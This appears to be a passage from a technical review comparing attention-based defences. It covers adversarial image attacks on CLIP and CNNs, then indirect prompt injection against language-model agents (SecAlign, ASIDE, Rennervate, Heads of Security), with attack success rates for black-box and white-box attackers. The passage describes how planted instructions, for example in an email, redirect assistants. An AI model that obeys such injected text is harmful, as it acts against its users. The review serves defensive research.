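CLIP offers a more informative signal. It places images and captions in a shared space and classifies an image by finding the closest caption, such as "a photo of a panda". It can therefore perform zero-shot classification, which means recognising categories without labelled training examples of them. Adversarial training on one dataset can damage this ability on others. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2024) uses the original CLIP as a reference while tuning a copy of it.

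Their attention map compares the representation of each image patch with that of the caption, so it shows which patches match the words. With A₀ for the map of the original model and A for that of the tuned one, the loss has the form

CE(x_adv, y) + α · d( A(x_adv), A₀(x) ) + β · d( A(x), A₀(x) )

The second term trains the tuned model to locate the panda in an attacked image in the same place that the original model locates it in the clean image. The third keeps the tuned model's maps for clean images close to the original model's. Yu and colleagues tuned the model on Tiny-ImageNet, tested it on 16 datasets, and reported a 9.58% improvement in zero-shot robust accuracy over the previous best method. Their method uses the caption for guidance that other methods get from annotators. But if the original CLIP attends to the wrong patches, the tuned model learns to do the same.

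### Aligning features with their gradients

*DeepDefense* takes the idea of image-like gradients into the hidden layers. For each chosen layer i with features Fᵢ, Lin and colleagues compute the gradient of the loss with respect to those features and train the two to point the same way:

L + Σᵢ βᵢ · [ 1 − cos( Fᵢ, ∇L with respect to Fᵢ ) ]

Their argument uses the image x as the first set of features. If the gradient is a multiple of x, a perturbation at right angles to x doesn't change the loss, to first order. A perturbation along x only changes the image's contrast, which they consider harmless.

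However, an attacker doesn't have to choose between these directions. For a gradient c · x, the FGSM step raises the loss by about ε|c| · ‖x‖₁, which can be large. The cosine controls the gradient's direction but doesn't constrain c, and the alignment methods for input gradients have the same gap.

The sign of the alignment is also a concern. Lin and colleagues train with squared error, which is (s − 1)² for a linear model with score s = w·x and a target of 1. The gradient with respect to x is 2(s − 1)w, and its product with x is 2s(s − 1). For a positive score, this product is positive only if s is greater than 1. Perfect alignment then means that the score has overshot its target, so an attack that increases this loss begins by strengthening the correct answer. Deep networks are more complicated, but the example shows how the alignment term could mislead an attack.

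Lin and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, five times for each method. Their baselines were ordinary training, adversarial training on a mix of clean and PGD images, an edge-alignment method and a network with layers that remove noise from its features. They ran fifteen attacks, mostly variants of FGSM and PGD, on images that all the networks classified correctly before the attack. Some of the average accuracies were:

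| Attack | Undefended | Adversarial | Denoising | Alignment, first layer | Alignment, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.42% | 53.17% | 62.57% | 77.21% | 77.86% |
| PGD | 8.28% | 24.62% | 16.55% | 73.17% | 74.57% |
| Auto-PGD | 0.12% | 42.52% | 43.03% | 55.41% | 57.82% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 0.00% | 28.04% | 29.34% | 21.53% | 19.35% |
| Square Attack | 8.13% | 27.90% | 28.20% | 54.34% | 57.25% |
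| AutoAttack | 86.34% | 87.53% | 87.61% | 86.36% | 86.54% |

The abstract highlights *DeepDefense*'s leads of 24.7 and 15.2 points over adversarial training under FGSM and Auto-PGD. Under targeted Auto-PGD, however, *DeepDefense* falls almost 9 points behind. Since the attacker can choose the attack, this result matters more than the ones where *DeepDefense* wins. The Square Attack result does support *DeepDefense*, because that attack uses no gradients. But a random search with limited queries can also miss adversarial examples that a well-aimed gradient attack finds.

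The AutoAttack row can't come from the same test as the other rows. AutoAttack includes targeted Auto-PGD, which on its own reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero, yet that network keeps 86.34% accuracy under AutoAttack. Either AutoAttack ran at a much smaller ε or it failed. In both cases, the row shows no advantage for alignment, since all the networks score within 1.5 points of each other.

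The alignment carried over poorly to new images. In the three-layer network, the cosine in the third layer averaged 0.94 on training images and 0.54 on test images. Lin and colleagues suggest data augmentation as a remedy. They didn't combine the term with adversarial training, the standard defence, so their experiments can't show whether the term adds anything to it.

### Deciding when the background helps

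*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves the target used in adversarial training. Some recent methods use inverse adversarial examples, which are images changed within ε to make the correct class more likely. These methods take the network's confident logits on such an image as the target for the attacked image. Luo and colleagues found that this confidence often comes from the background. As the inverse perturbation grew stronger, the network's attention map overlapped more with the background and less with the object.

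Their earlier method, DHAT, removed the background's contribution entirely. That goes too far for some classes. When they cut the backgrounds out of ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell for many classes and rose for others. The new method, HICAT, therefore decides image by image how much to remove:

z* = z_inv − w(x) · z_bg

Here z_inv are the logits for the inverse example, and z_bg are the logits for its background alone. A Grad-CAM map from a separate, frozen network isolates the background. Suppose z_inv is 6 for "panda" and 3 for "gibbon", and z_bg, from the forest behind the animal, is 1 and 2. With w = 1, the target becomes 5 and 1, which favors "panda" more clearly. With w = 0, it stays at 6 and 3.

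HICAT adds two terms to the adversarial loss. One pulls the predictions on the attacked image towards z*. The other decreases as the component of z_inv orthogonal to z_bg grows. The network could lower this second term simply by scaling up all its logits, but that would not distort AutoAttack's results, because AutoAttack includes an attack that is unaffected by logit scale.

The weight w(x) is (1 − b)/2, where b is a score between −1 and 1 that a small network learns to predict. The program computes the training values for b from a classifier's confidence in the correct class, p on the whole image and p′ on the background alone. If p is larger, the formula reduces to

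b = (p − p′) / (p − p′ + ξ)

with ξ a constant for numerical stability, and if p′ is larger, b is negative in the same way. When ξ is tiny, b is close to 1 or −1 for almost any difference. An image with p = 0.90 and p′ = 0.10 gets nearly the same score as one with p = 0.90 and p′ = 0.89, though the background is almost useless in the first and almost sufficient in the second. Luo and colleagues interpret a positive score as a sign of a supportive or neutral background. Strictly, it shows only that adding the object raises the classifier's confidence.

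Whatever the score measures, the evaluation is more thorough than that of *DeepDefense*. The attacks were PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps, C&W and AutoAttack. All seven baselines are forms of adversarial training: MART, AWP, FSR, CFA, UIAT, SGLR and DHAT. DHAT came closest under AutoAttack on each of these benchmarks:

| Dataset and network | MART | DHAT | HICAT | HICAT, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
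| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 50.67% | 53.10% | 54.56% | 85.92% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 27.25% | 30.17% | 31.24% | 62.38% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet | 38.94% | 41.70% | 42.85% | 67.12% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 44.71% | 48.91% | 50.24% | 69.77% |

HICAT also has higher clean accuracy than DHAT in every row, by 1.2 to 3.2 points, so it didn't sacrifice clean accuracy for robustness. The first two rows use ε = 8/255 and the third uses 4/255. The paper gives 8/255 for the transformer too, but this may be a misprint, because 50% accuracy at that strength would be extraordinary compared with the 56% that an adversarially trained Swin-B reached at 4/255.

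HICAT uses its masks and bias estimator only during training. Unlike CAS, it produces an ordinary classifier with no added module for an attacker to target, which makes the AutoAttack results easier to trust.

The ablation used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.21% with neither added term, 49.18% with the first term and a fixed w of 0.5, 49.81% when the estimator set w, and 50.25% with all components. The estimator therefore added about 0.6 points. The table also appears to include a run that scored 48.70% with the estimator but neither of the terms it acts through. The estimator would have no effect on the loss in that run, so the half-point gain would have to be chance. The estimator added more on the WideResNet, where fixed weights gave 52.99% and adaptive weights gave 54.56%.

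Better masks improved both robustness and clean accuracy. Replacing Grad-CAM with Integrated Gradients raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 54.56% to 55.08%, and using SAM, a large model built to outline objects, raised it to 56.10%. Clean accuracy rose to 87.42% with SAM. This is some of the best evidence that information about the object's location contributes to robustness. A run with shuffled masks would test this further.

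## Can attention be trained so that language models ignore injected instructions?

Training a language model's attention can make it obey far fewer injected instructions. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, trained a small set of attention controls in GPT-OSS-20B, an openly released OpenAI model. The controls cut the success rate of a learned attack from 97% to 10%. An attacker who could read the model's parameters still succeeded in most cases, but needed about three times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate. Unlike most of the image methods described so far, this training does not penalize measured influence.

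### Reading text without obeying it

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward a bank statement to a stranger. The assistant receives the user's request and the email as one sequence of tokens, and may treat the planted instruction as a second request. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction arrives through retrieved material instead of the user's message.

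The limit ε has no useful counterpart here. An attacker can change a pixel by as little as 1/255, but can only replace a token with another whole token, such as "send" with "sell". The attacker may also write an entire email or web page, so capping the number of changed words would make little sense. The threat model instead lets the attacker write in the retrieved text but not in the user's message. An attacker who has the model's parameters can still use gradients to guess which token to swap, but has to test each swap because the change is too large for gradients to predict its effect reliably.

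The defender's aim also differs. An image classifier can safely ignore a perturbation, but an assistant summarising the email has to report that it asks for a bank statement without sending one. Making the model insensitive to all untrusted text would stop the attack but also ruin the summary. Shilov and colleagues call the goal instruction–data separation, meaning that the model may read and analyse external data but should not treat anything in it as an instruction.

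Tests report both the attack success rate and the utility, which is the share of the user's tasks that the model completes. A low attack success rate means little without the utility, because a model that has lost the ability to call tools can't follow an injected instruction to forward data.

### Heads that turn towards the injection

The interest in attention comes partly from a study of what attention heads do during an attack. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, added up the attention weights aᵢ that a head gives to the user's instruction I when it updates the last token of the prompt:

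A(I) = Σ over i in I of aᵢ

Hung and colleagues chose the last token because it influences the model's output most directly. In Llama-3-8B, some attention heads put much of their weight on the user's instruction when the data were harmless, but shifted it to the planted instruction when the data contained one. They call this shift the distraction effect. Attacks with higher success rates also drew more attention away from the user's instruction.

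To find the heads that show the effect most reliably, they keep a head only if

(μ_N − kσ_N) − (μ_A + kσ_A) > 0

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of A(I) on normal prompts (N) and attacked ones (A), and k is 4. A head that averages 0.60 on normal prompts and 0.20 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 0.03 on both, passes because 0.48 exceeds 0.32. The test prompts were 30 random sentences written by GPT-4, with and without a simple injection. Only about 0.3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B passed.

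The detector, also called Attention Tracker, averages A(I) over the chosen heads and flags the prompt if the average is low. On two datasets of short prompts, it had an AUROC between 0.97 and 1.00 for all five models tested. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen attacked prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tried the method on agents, which are systems that call tools and act on the results. They also built a variant, AttnDA, that uses every head. It weights each head by the difference between its attacked and normal averages, divided by the sum of the two variances. These are the average AUROCs for the same five models:

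| Dataset | Attention Tracker, synthetic training data | Attention Tracker, same dataset | AttnDA, synthetic training data | AttnDA, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

AgentDojo places injections inside long, structured tool outputs, where Attention Tracker is barely better than guessing. AttnDA reaches 0.94 after training on AgentDojo itself, so attention still carries a signal, but the pattern is different. In Qwen2-1.5B, a small model, 41.7% of heads attended more to the user's instruction under attack. Attention Tracker's selection rule discards all of these heads.

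The AgentDojo figures come from only 51 samples, and when Kawasaki and Lee resampled the data, about a quarter of the heads in Qwen2-1.5B did not shift in a consistent direction. Even so, the results give reason to doubt any training term that pushes every head in the same direction.

### Does an attention weight explain a decision?

Even a perfect detector wouldn't prove that the shift in attention causes the model to follow the injected instruction. The shift could instead be a result of earlier layers having already recognised the injected text as an instruction.

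Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's decisions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace found that the weights in text models often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of importance. They could also often find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, which makes it hard to call the original weights the reason for the prediction.

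In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each text, apart from the rest of the model, so a trained model might never produce them. They also argued that whether attention explains a decision depends on what counts as an explanation. Attention weights may give one plausible account of a decision without being the only one.

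*Important You should give me full credits!* (2026) examines language models that grade student answers containing planted instructions. The planted text drew more attention than the marking rubric. Several warnings in the prompt all reduced this attention, but some protected the grading much better than others. A drop in attention to an injection is therefore not enough to predict what the model will do.

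Causal ablation gives stronger evidence because it changes the attention and then measures the behaviour. If blocking a head's access to the injected instructions stops the model from following them, that access contributed to the behaviour. An ablation with no effect doesn't prove that a head is irrelevant, because other heads may compensate. Training only the attention is a similar experiment, since any change in behaviour must come through the attention.

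### SecAlign: training on pairs of answers

SecAlign trains the model's behaviour and does not specify how the network should achieve it. Each training prompt x combines a user's instruction with data that contain a planted one. It comes with two answers: y⁺ follows the user's instruction and y⁻ follows the planted one. Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

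Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the answer y given x, π₀ is the same probability for the original model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Shilov and colleagues set β to 0.1. At the start of training, π equals π₀ and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Doubling the probability of y⁺ and halving that of y⁻ lowers the loss to about 0.63.

SecAlign resembles adversarial training, but it takes its planted instructions from a fixed dataset instead of generating new attacks on the current model. Models can learn shortcuts from a fixed dataset. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) explains that the original SecAlign always put the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. When the user's request came last, the model could return an empty answer. Randomising the position of the injections reduced this problem.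 The improved recipe is called SecAlign++, and the SecAlign results below refer to it.

Newer methods try to use a better reference than the original model's response to an attacked prompt. *SecPO* (2026) points out that the usual regularisation keeps the model close to its original, insecure behaviour on such prompts. *SecOPD* (2026) gives a frozen copy of the model the same prompt without the injection and uses it to score each token of the trained model's answer. Training therefore favours answers that would make sense without the injection.

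### ASIDE: rotating untrusted tokens

ASIDE marks each token's source within the network itself. A language model converts every token into a vector, its embedding, and ASIDE rotates the embeddings of untrusted tokens by 90 degrees. In two dimensions, this would turn (3, 1) into (−1, 3), which has the same length but a different direction. The word "send" in an email then has a different vector from "send" in the user's request. The model can learn to treat the two differently, and an attacker who controls only the words can't remove the rotation.

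*Semantic Overlays* (2026) also marks untrusted text but keeps the original model frozen. The six benchmarks in its evaluation all use attacks written without knowledge of the defence, so the results don't measure how well it resists adaptive attacks.

### A detector that deletes suspicious tokens

*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, from December 2025, presents a system called Rennervate, which trains a detector and leaves the language model unchanged. The detector uses the attention weights from the model's response tokens to each token of the retrieved text. It learns how to combine these weights across attention heads and response tokens, and gives each retrieved token a score for belonging to a planted instruction.

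The program then averages each token's score with those of its neighbours and deletes the tokens whose averaged scores are still suspicious. It reports an attack if enough of these tokens appear in a row. Deleting them lets the assistant finish the user's task, whereas only reporting the attack would not.

The researchers built a dataset of 100,000 injection examples, covering five attack methods and 300 tasks. They report that Rennervate outperforms 15 other defences and is robust against attackers who know how it works. But it doesn't change the language model, so the model remains as vulnerable as before to any injected instruction that the detector misses.

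### Gates on attention heads

Heads of Security, the method of Shilov and colleagues, changes the attention inside the language model. It starts by assigning each token to one of three channels:

- The trusted channel holds the system's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own output.
- The untrusted channel usually holds the results of tool calls, such as web pages and emails.
- The template channel holds the markers that chat software places around messages.

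The software that assembles the prompt assigns each token's channel, so the model doesn't have to infer where a sentence came from, and an attacker can't change the channel by choosing different words.

Heads of Security adds a bias to each token's score, sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d, before the head applies the softmax:

sⱼ + log σ(g)

The trained number g depends on the head, the channel of the token that the head is updating and the channel of token j. Since the softmax exponentiates the scores, and exp(log σ(g)) = σ(g), the attention weight becomes

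aⱼ = σⱼ exp(sⱼ) / Σₘ σₘ exp(sₘ)

where σⱼ is the value of σ(g) for token j. This value, the gate, lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies the token's share before the weights are made to add up to one.

If an attention head gives equal scores to one token from the user's request and one from a planted instruction, each has a weight of 0.5 without gates. With gates of 1 and 0.1, the weights become 1/1.1 = 0.91 and 0.1/1.1 = 0.09. (Shilov and colleagues give the user's token a weight of 0.99 in a similar example, but that would need a gate of about 0.01 on the planted token.) Other heads can keep their gates open, so the model can still read the planted text and report its contents.

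A gate of 0.1 lowers a score by a fixed 2.3, which an attacker may be able to overcome. If the planted token's score is 3 higher than the trusted token's, its weight is 0.95 without the gate and still 0.67 with it. Planting more tokens can also offset the gate. Ten planted tokens with gates of 0.1 have the same total weight as one trusted token with an equal score and a gate of 1.

The softmax cancels any factor that all tokens share, so only the differences between gates affect the result. Training starts with every g equal to 1, so every gate is 0.73 and the model behaves exactly as it did before. For the same reason, the trained gates in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B have no effect on a prompt whose tokens all belong to one channel.

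Each head has nine gates, one for each ordered pair of channels. Llama-3.3-70B has 64 heads in each of its 80 layers, which gives 9 × 64 × 80 = 46,080 trained values. SecAlign trains 349 million parameters for the same model. GPT-OSS-20B needs 18,432 gate values, including some for an extra slot that can receive attention but corresponds to no token.

Heads of Security freezes all the original parameters and trains the gates using DPO on pairs of answers, as in SecAlign. The loss depends on the model's behaviour and contains no attribution, no target for the attention weights and no penalty on the gates. A gate tends to close if closing it makes y⁺ more probable relative to y⁻.

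### Why every head needs its own gate

A simpler approach is to reduce attention to untrusted text by the same amount in every head. Shilov and colleagues tested this on GPT-OSS-20B without training. The table compares it with two versions of the learned gates, trained at different learning rates. AgentDyn runs on the same software as AgentDojo but has shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. Utility is measured under attack, and the number after "uniform" is the untrusted gate as a fraction of the trusted one.

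| Gates | AgentDojo, utility | AgentDojo, attack success | AgentDyn, utility | AgentDyn, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 23.8% | 47.3% | 38.2% |
| Uniform, 0.24 | 60.8% | 11.1% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
| Uniform, 0.09 | 50.8% | 1.5% | 31.6% | 5.0% |
| Uniform, 0.04 | 22.6% | below 0.4% | 2.7% | below 0.4% |
| Learned, rate 0.05 | 61.8% | 1.7% | 45.9% | 3.9% |
| Learned, rate 0.1 | 59.6% | 1.1% | 38.8% | 0.9% |

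A moderate uniform gate reduces attacks and also helps the user, probably because fewer injections divert the model from its task. Stronger uniform gates stop nearly all the attacks but also prevent the model from using text it needs. On AgentDojo, at an attack success rate between 1% and 2%, the learned gates have 9 to 11 points more utility than the uniform one. This is good evidence that the choice for each head matters. It doesn't rule out penalizing attention to untrusted text during training, because the network could adapt to the penalty.

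### Black-box attacks

The main black-box attack is a second language model, trained by reinforcement learning to write injections that succeed against a particular target. Shilov and colleagues trained several of these attackers and tested each on 100 new cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents that use tools. An attack succeeds if the target's first tool call is to the tool that the attacker wants. These are the success rates on GPT-OSS-20B:

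| Model the attacker trained against | Undefended | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GPT-OSS-20B | 95% | 27% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with Heads of Security | 89% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87% | 31% | 2% |
| Highest | 97% | 85% | 10% |

InjecAgent's own fixed attacks succeeded 0% of the time against all three versions, so only the learned attackers showed a difference between them.

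The attacker trained against the gates succeeded against them less often than the attacker trained against SecAlign did. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the gate-trained attacker had too few successes to learn from, since only 3.2% of its attempts succeeded during training. An attacker with a better starting point could therefore succeed more than 10% of the time.

The result also depends on how much the model reasons before it acts. The table uses the medium reasoning setting. At the low setting, the highest attack success rate was 36% with the gates, 82% with SecAlign and 100% without a defence, so the gates still did best, but by a smaller margin. On Llama-3.3-70B, the highest rates were 1% with the gates, 82% with SecAlign and 99% without a defence.

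SecAlign is the closest equivalent to the adversarially trained baseline in image experiments. On GPT-OSS-20B, SecAlign and Heads of Security used the same pairs of answers and the same objective, so the training data can't explain the difference in their results. But Heads of Security also differs from SecAlign in adjusting only attention, training far fewer parameters and building exact channel labels into the computation. Training an equally small number of parameters elsewhere in the network would help to show whether the difference in results comes from attention itself.

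### White-box attacks

For the white-box test, Shilov and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, develop an existing attack further against the gates over 50 rounds. They then ran the selected version on 100 cases from each of two benchmarks. It reached a 50% success rate on GPT-OSS-20B after the following amounts of computation:

| Benchmark | Undefended or SecAlign | Heads of Security | Ratio |
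|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 2.2–2.3 × 10¹⁶ operations | 6 × 10¹⁶ operations | 2.6–2.7 |
| InjecAgent | 0.85–0.95 × 10¹⁶ operations | 3.0 × 10¹⁶ operations | 3.2–3.6 |

The gates delay this attack but don't stop it. With the full budget of 10¹⁷ operations per case, the attack succeeded on InjecAgent in 90% of cases against the gates, compared with 95% against the undefended model and 100% against SecAlign. A case counted as a success if any text the attack found during its search worked.

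Adapting the attack made a large difference on InjecAgent, where the original attack succeeded in only 2% of cases against the gates, compared with 31% against the undefended model. On AgentDojo, the original attack already succeeded in 48% of cases against the gates, compared with 55% against the undefended model.

On Llama-3.3-70B, the gates showed no advantage over SecAlign. The adapted attack succeeded in 12 of 20 AgentDojo cases against the undefended model, 7 against the gates and 6 against SecAlign. The sample is too small to rank the two defences.

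### Effects on ordinary tasks

A few-shot prompt shows the model some worked examples before the real question. Heads of Security nearly preserves accuracy on such prompts, but SecAlign often doesn't. MMLU and MMLU-Pro are broad sets of multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K contains school math problems.

| Model and test | Undefended | SecAlign | ASIDE | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, MMLU-Pro, no examples | 72.0% | 71.6% | 71.7% | 72.3% |
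| GPT-OSS-20B, MMLU-Pro, five examples | 68.3% | 59.4% | 52.1% | 67.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MMLU, five examples | 82.3% | 54.4% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU-Pro, five examples | 56.3% | 16.1% | not tested | 54.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GSM8K, one example | 93.7% | 2.0% | not tested | 93.2% |

The Llama model with SecAlign often answered one of the worked examples instead of the final question. Putting each example in a separate turn raised its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 16.1% to 54.0%, so the model hadn't lost the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues think SecAlign learned a shortcut from its single-turn training data, and that more varied data might prevent this. The gates were much less able to learn such a shortcut, because they can only change how the model divides attention between channels.

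The gates reduce utility more on agent tasks. On Llama-3.3-70B, they lowered utility on AgentDyn from 33.7% to 18.3% when there was no attack, while SecAlign raised it to 41.7%. The headline results for GPT-OSS-20B, including the 10% black-box result, use the highest of four learning rates, 0.1, which gives the strongest protection. At that rate, utility without an attack on AgentDyn's harder agent tasks was 41.7%, compared with 58.3% for the undefended model. The lowest rate kept utility at 55.0%, but attacks succeeded 8.9% of the time instead of 0.9%.

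ASIDE did worst with agents, solving only 9 of 95 AgentDojo tasks when there was no attack. In 79 of the 95, it never obtained a result from a tool. But Shilov and colleagues had to adapt ASIDE to a reasoning model, which its original design didn't cover. In a simpler test of instruction–data separation, their chosen version reduced attack success from 71.3% to 8.7% and lowered utility only from 93.0% to 89.6%. The tool failures may therefore come from the adaptation rather than the idea of rotating embeddings.

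### Switching groups of gates off

To see what the gates had learned, Shilov and colleagues computed for each head

Δ = log σ(g_TT) − log σ(g_TU)

where g_TT controls attention from trusted tokens to trusted ones and g_TU controls attention from trusted tokens to untrusted ones. The head in the worked example has Δ = log 1 − log 0.1, or about 2.3. Most heads in GPT-OSS-20B had a positive Δ, so training had shifted their attention away from untrusted text. A minority had shifted towards it.

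They then kept the gates in one group of heads and switched off those in the other, which returned the second group to its original behaviour. The task was to summarise emails from LLMail-Inject, a collection of attacks on an email assistant, and to flag any injected instructions.

| Gates in use | Sent the attacker's email | Flagged the injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.03% |
| Only those that shift attention away from untrusted text | 0.31% | 3.60% |
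| Only those that shift attention towards untrusted text | 0.32% | 28.20% |
| All | 0.37% | 3.11% |

Gates that increase attention to untrusted text make the model flag injections about two and a half times as often, which supports Shilov and colleagues' suggestion that the heads they act on help the model recognise injections. With all the gates active, however, the model flags fewer injections than it did without a defence, so users would get fewer warnings.

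The ablation gives less evidence about how the gates prevent obedience. All the sending rates are below 1%, and the two groups reduce them by almost the same amount. If reading less of the injection were the only protection, the gates that increase attention to it should have raised the sending rates. Repeating the ablation under the learned attack, which succeeds far more often, would better test which heads prevent the model from obeying.

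A second analysis used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. The probes identified tool output correctly more often with the gates, and injected text looked less like a message from the user. This fits the intended mechanism, but the evidence is correlational, like Hung and colleagues' attention measurements.

### Dependence on correct labels

Heads of Security needs someone to decide which text is trusted. If the software marks a malicious document as trusted, the gates offer no special protection against it. Some legitimate tasks also require the model to follow external instructions, such as those for installing a program, and a strict boundary would interfere with them. Shilov and colleagues therefore propose the gates as one part of a larger defence. The method also requires standard attention, which computes a separate weight for each token,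 so it can't be applied directly to newer architectures that don't compute those weights.

Heads of Security has so far been tested only by its designers. They trained a black-box attacker and developed a white-box attack against the gates, both with limited budgets. They acknowledge that a capable attacker could still succeed. Independent tests could find the defense weaker, as they did for Attention Tracker, whose near-perfect scores on short prompts fell almost to chance on AgentDojo.
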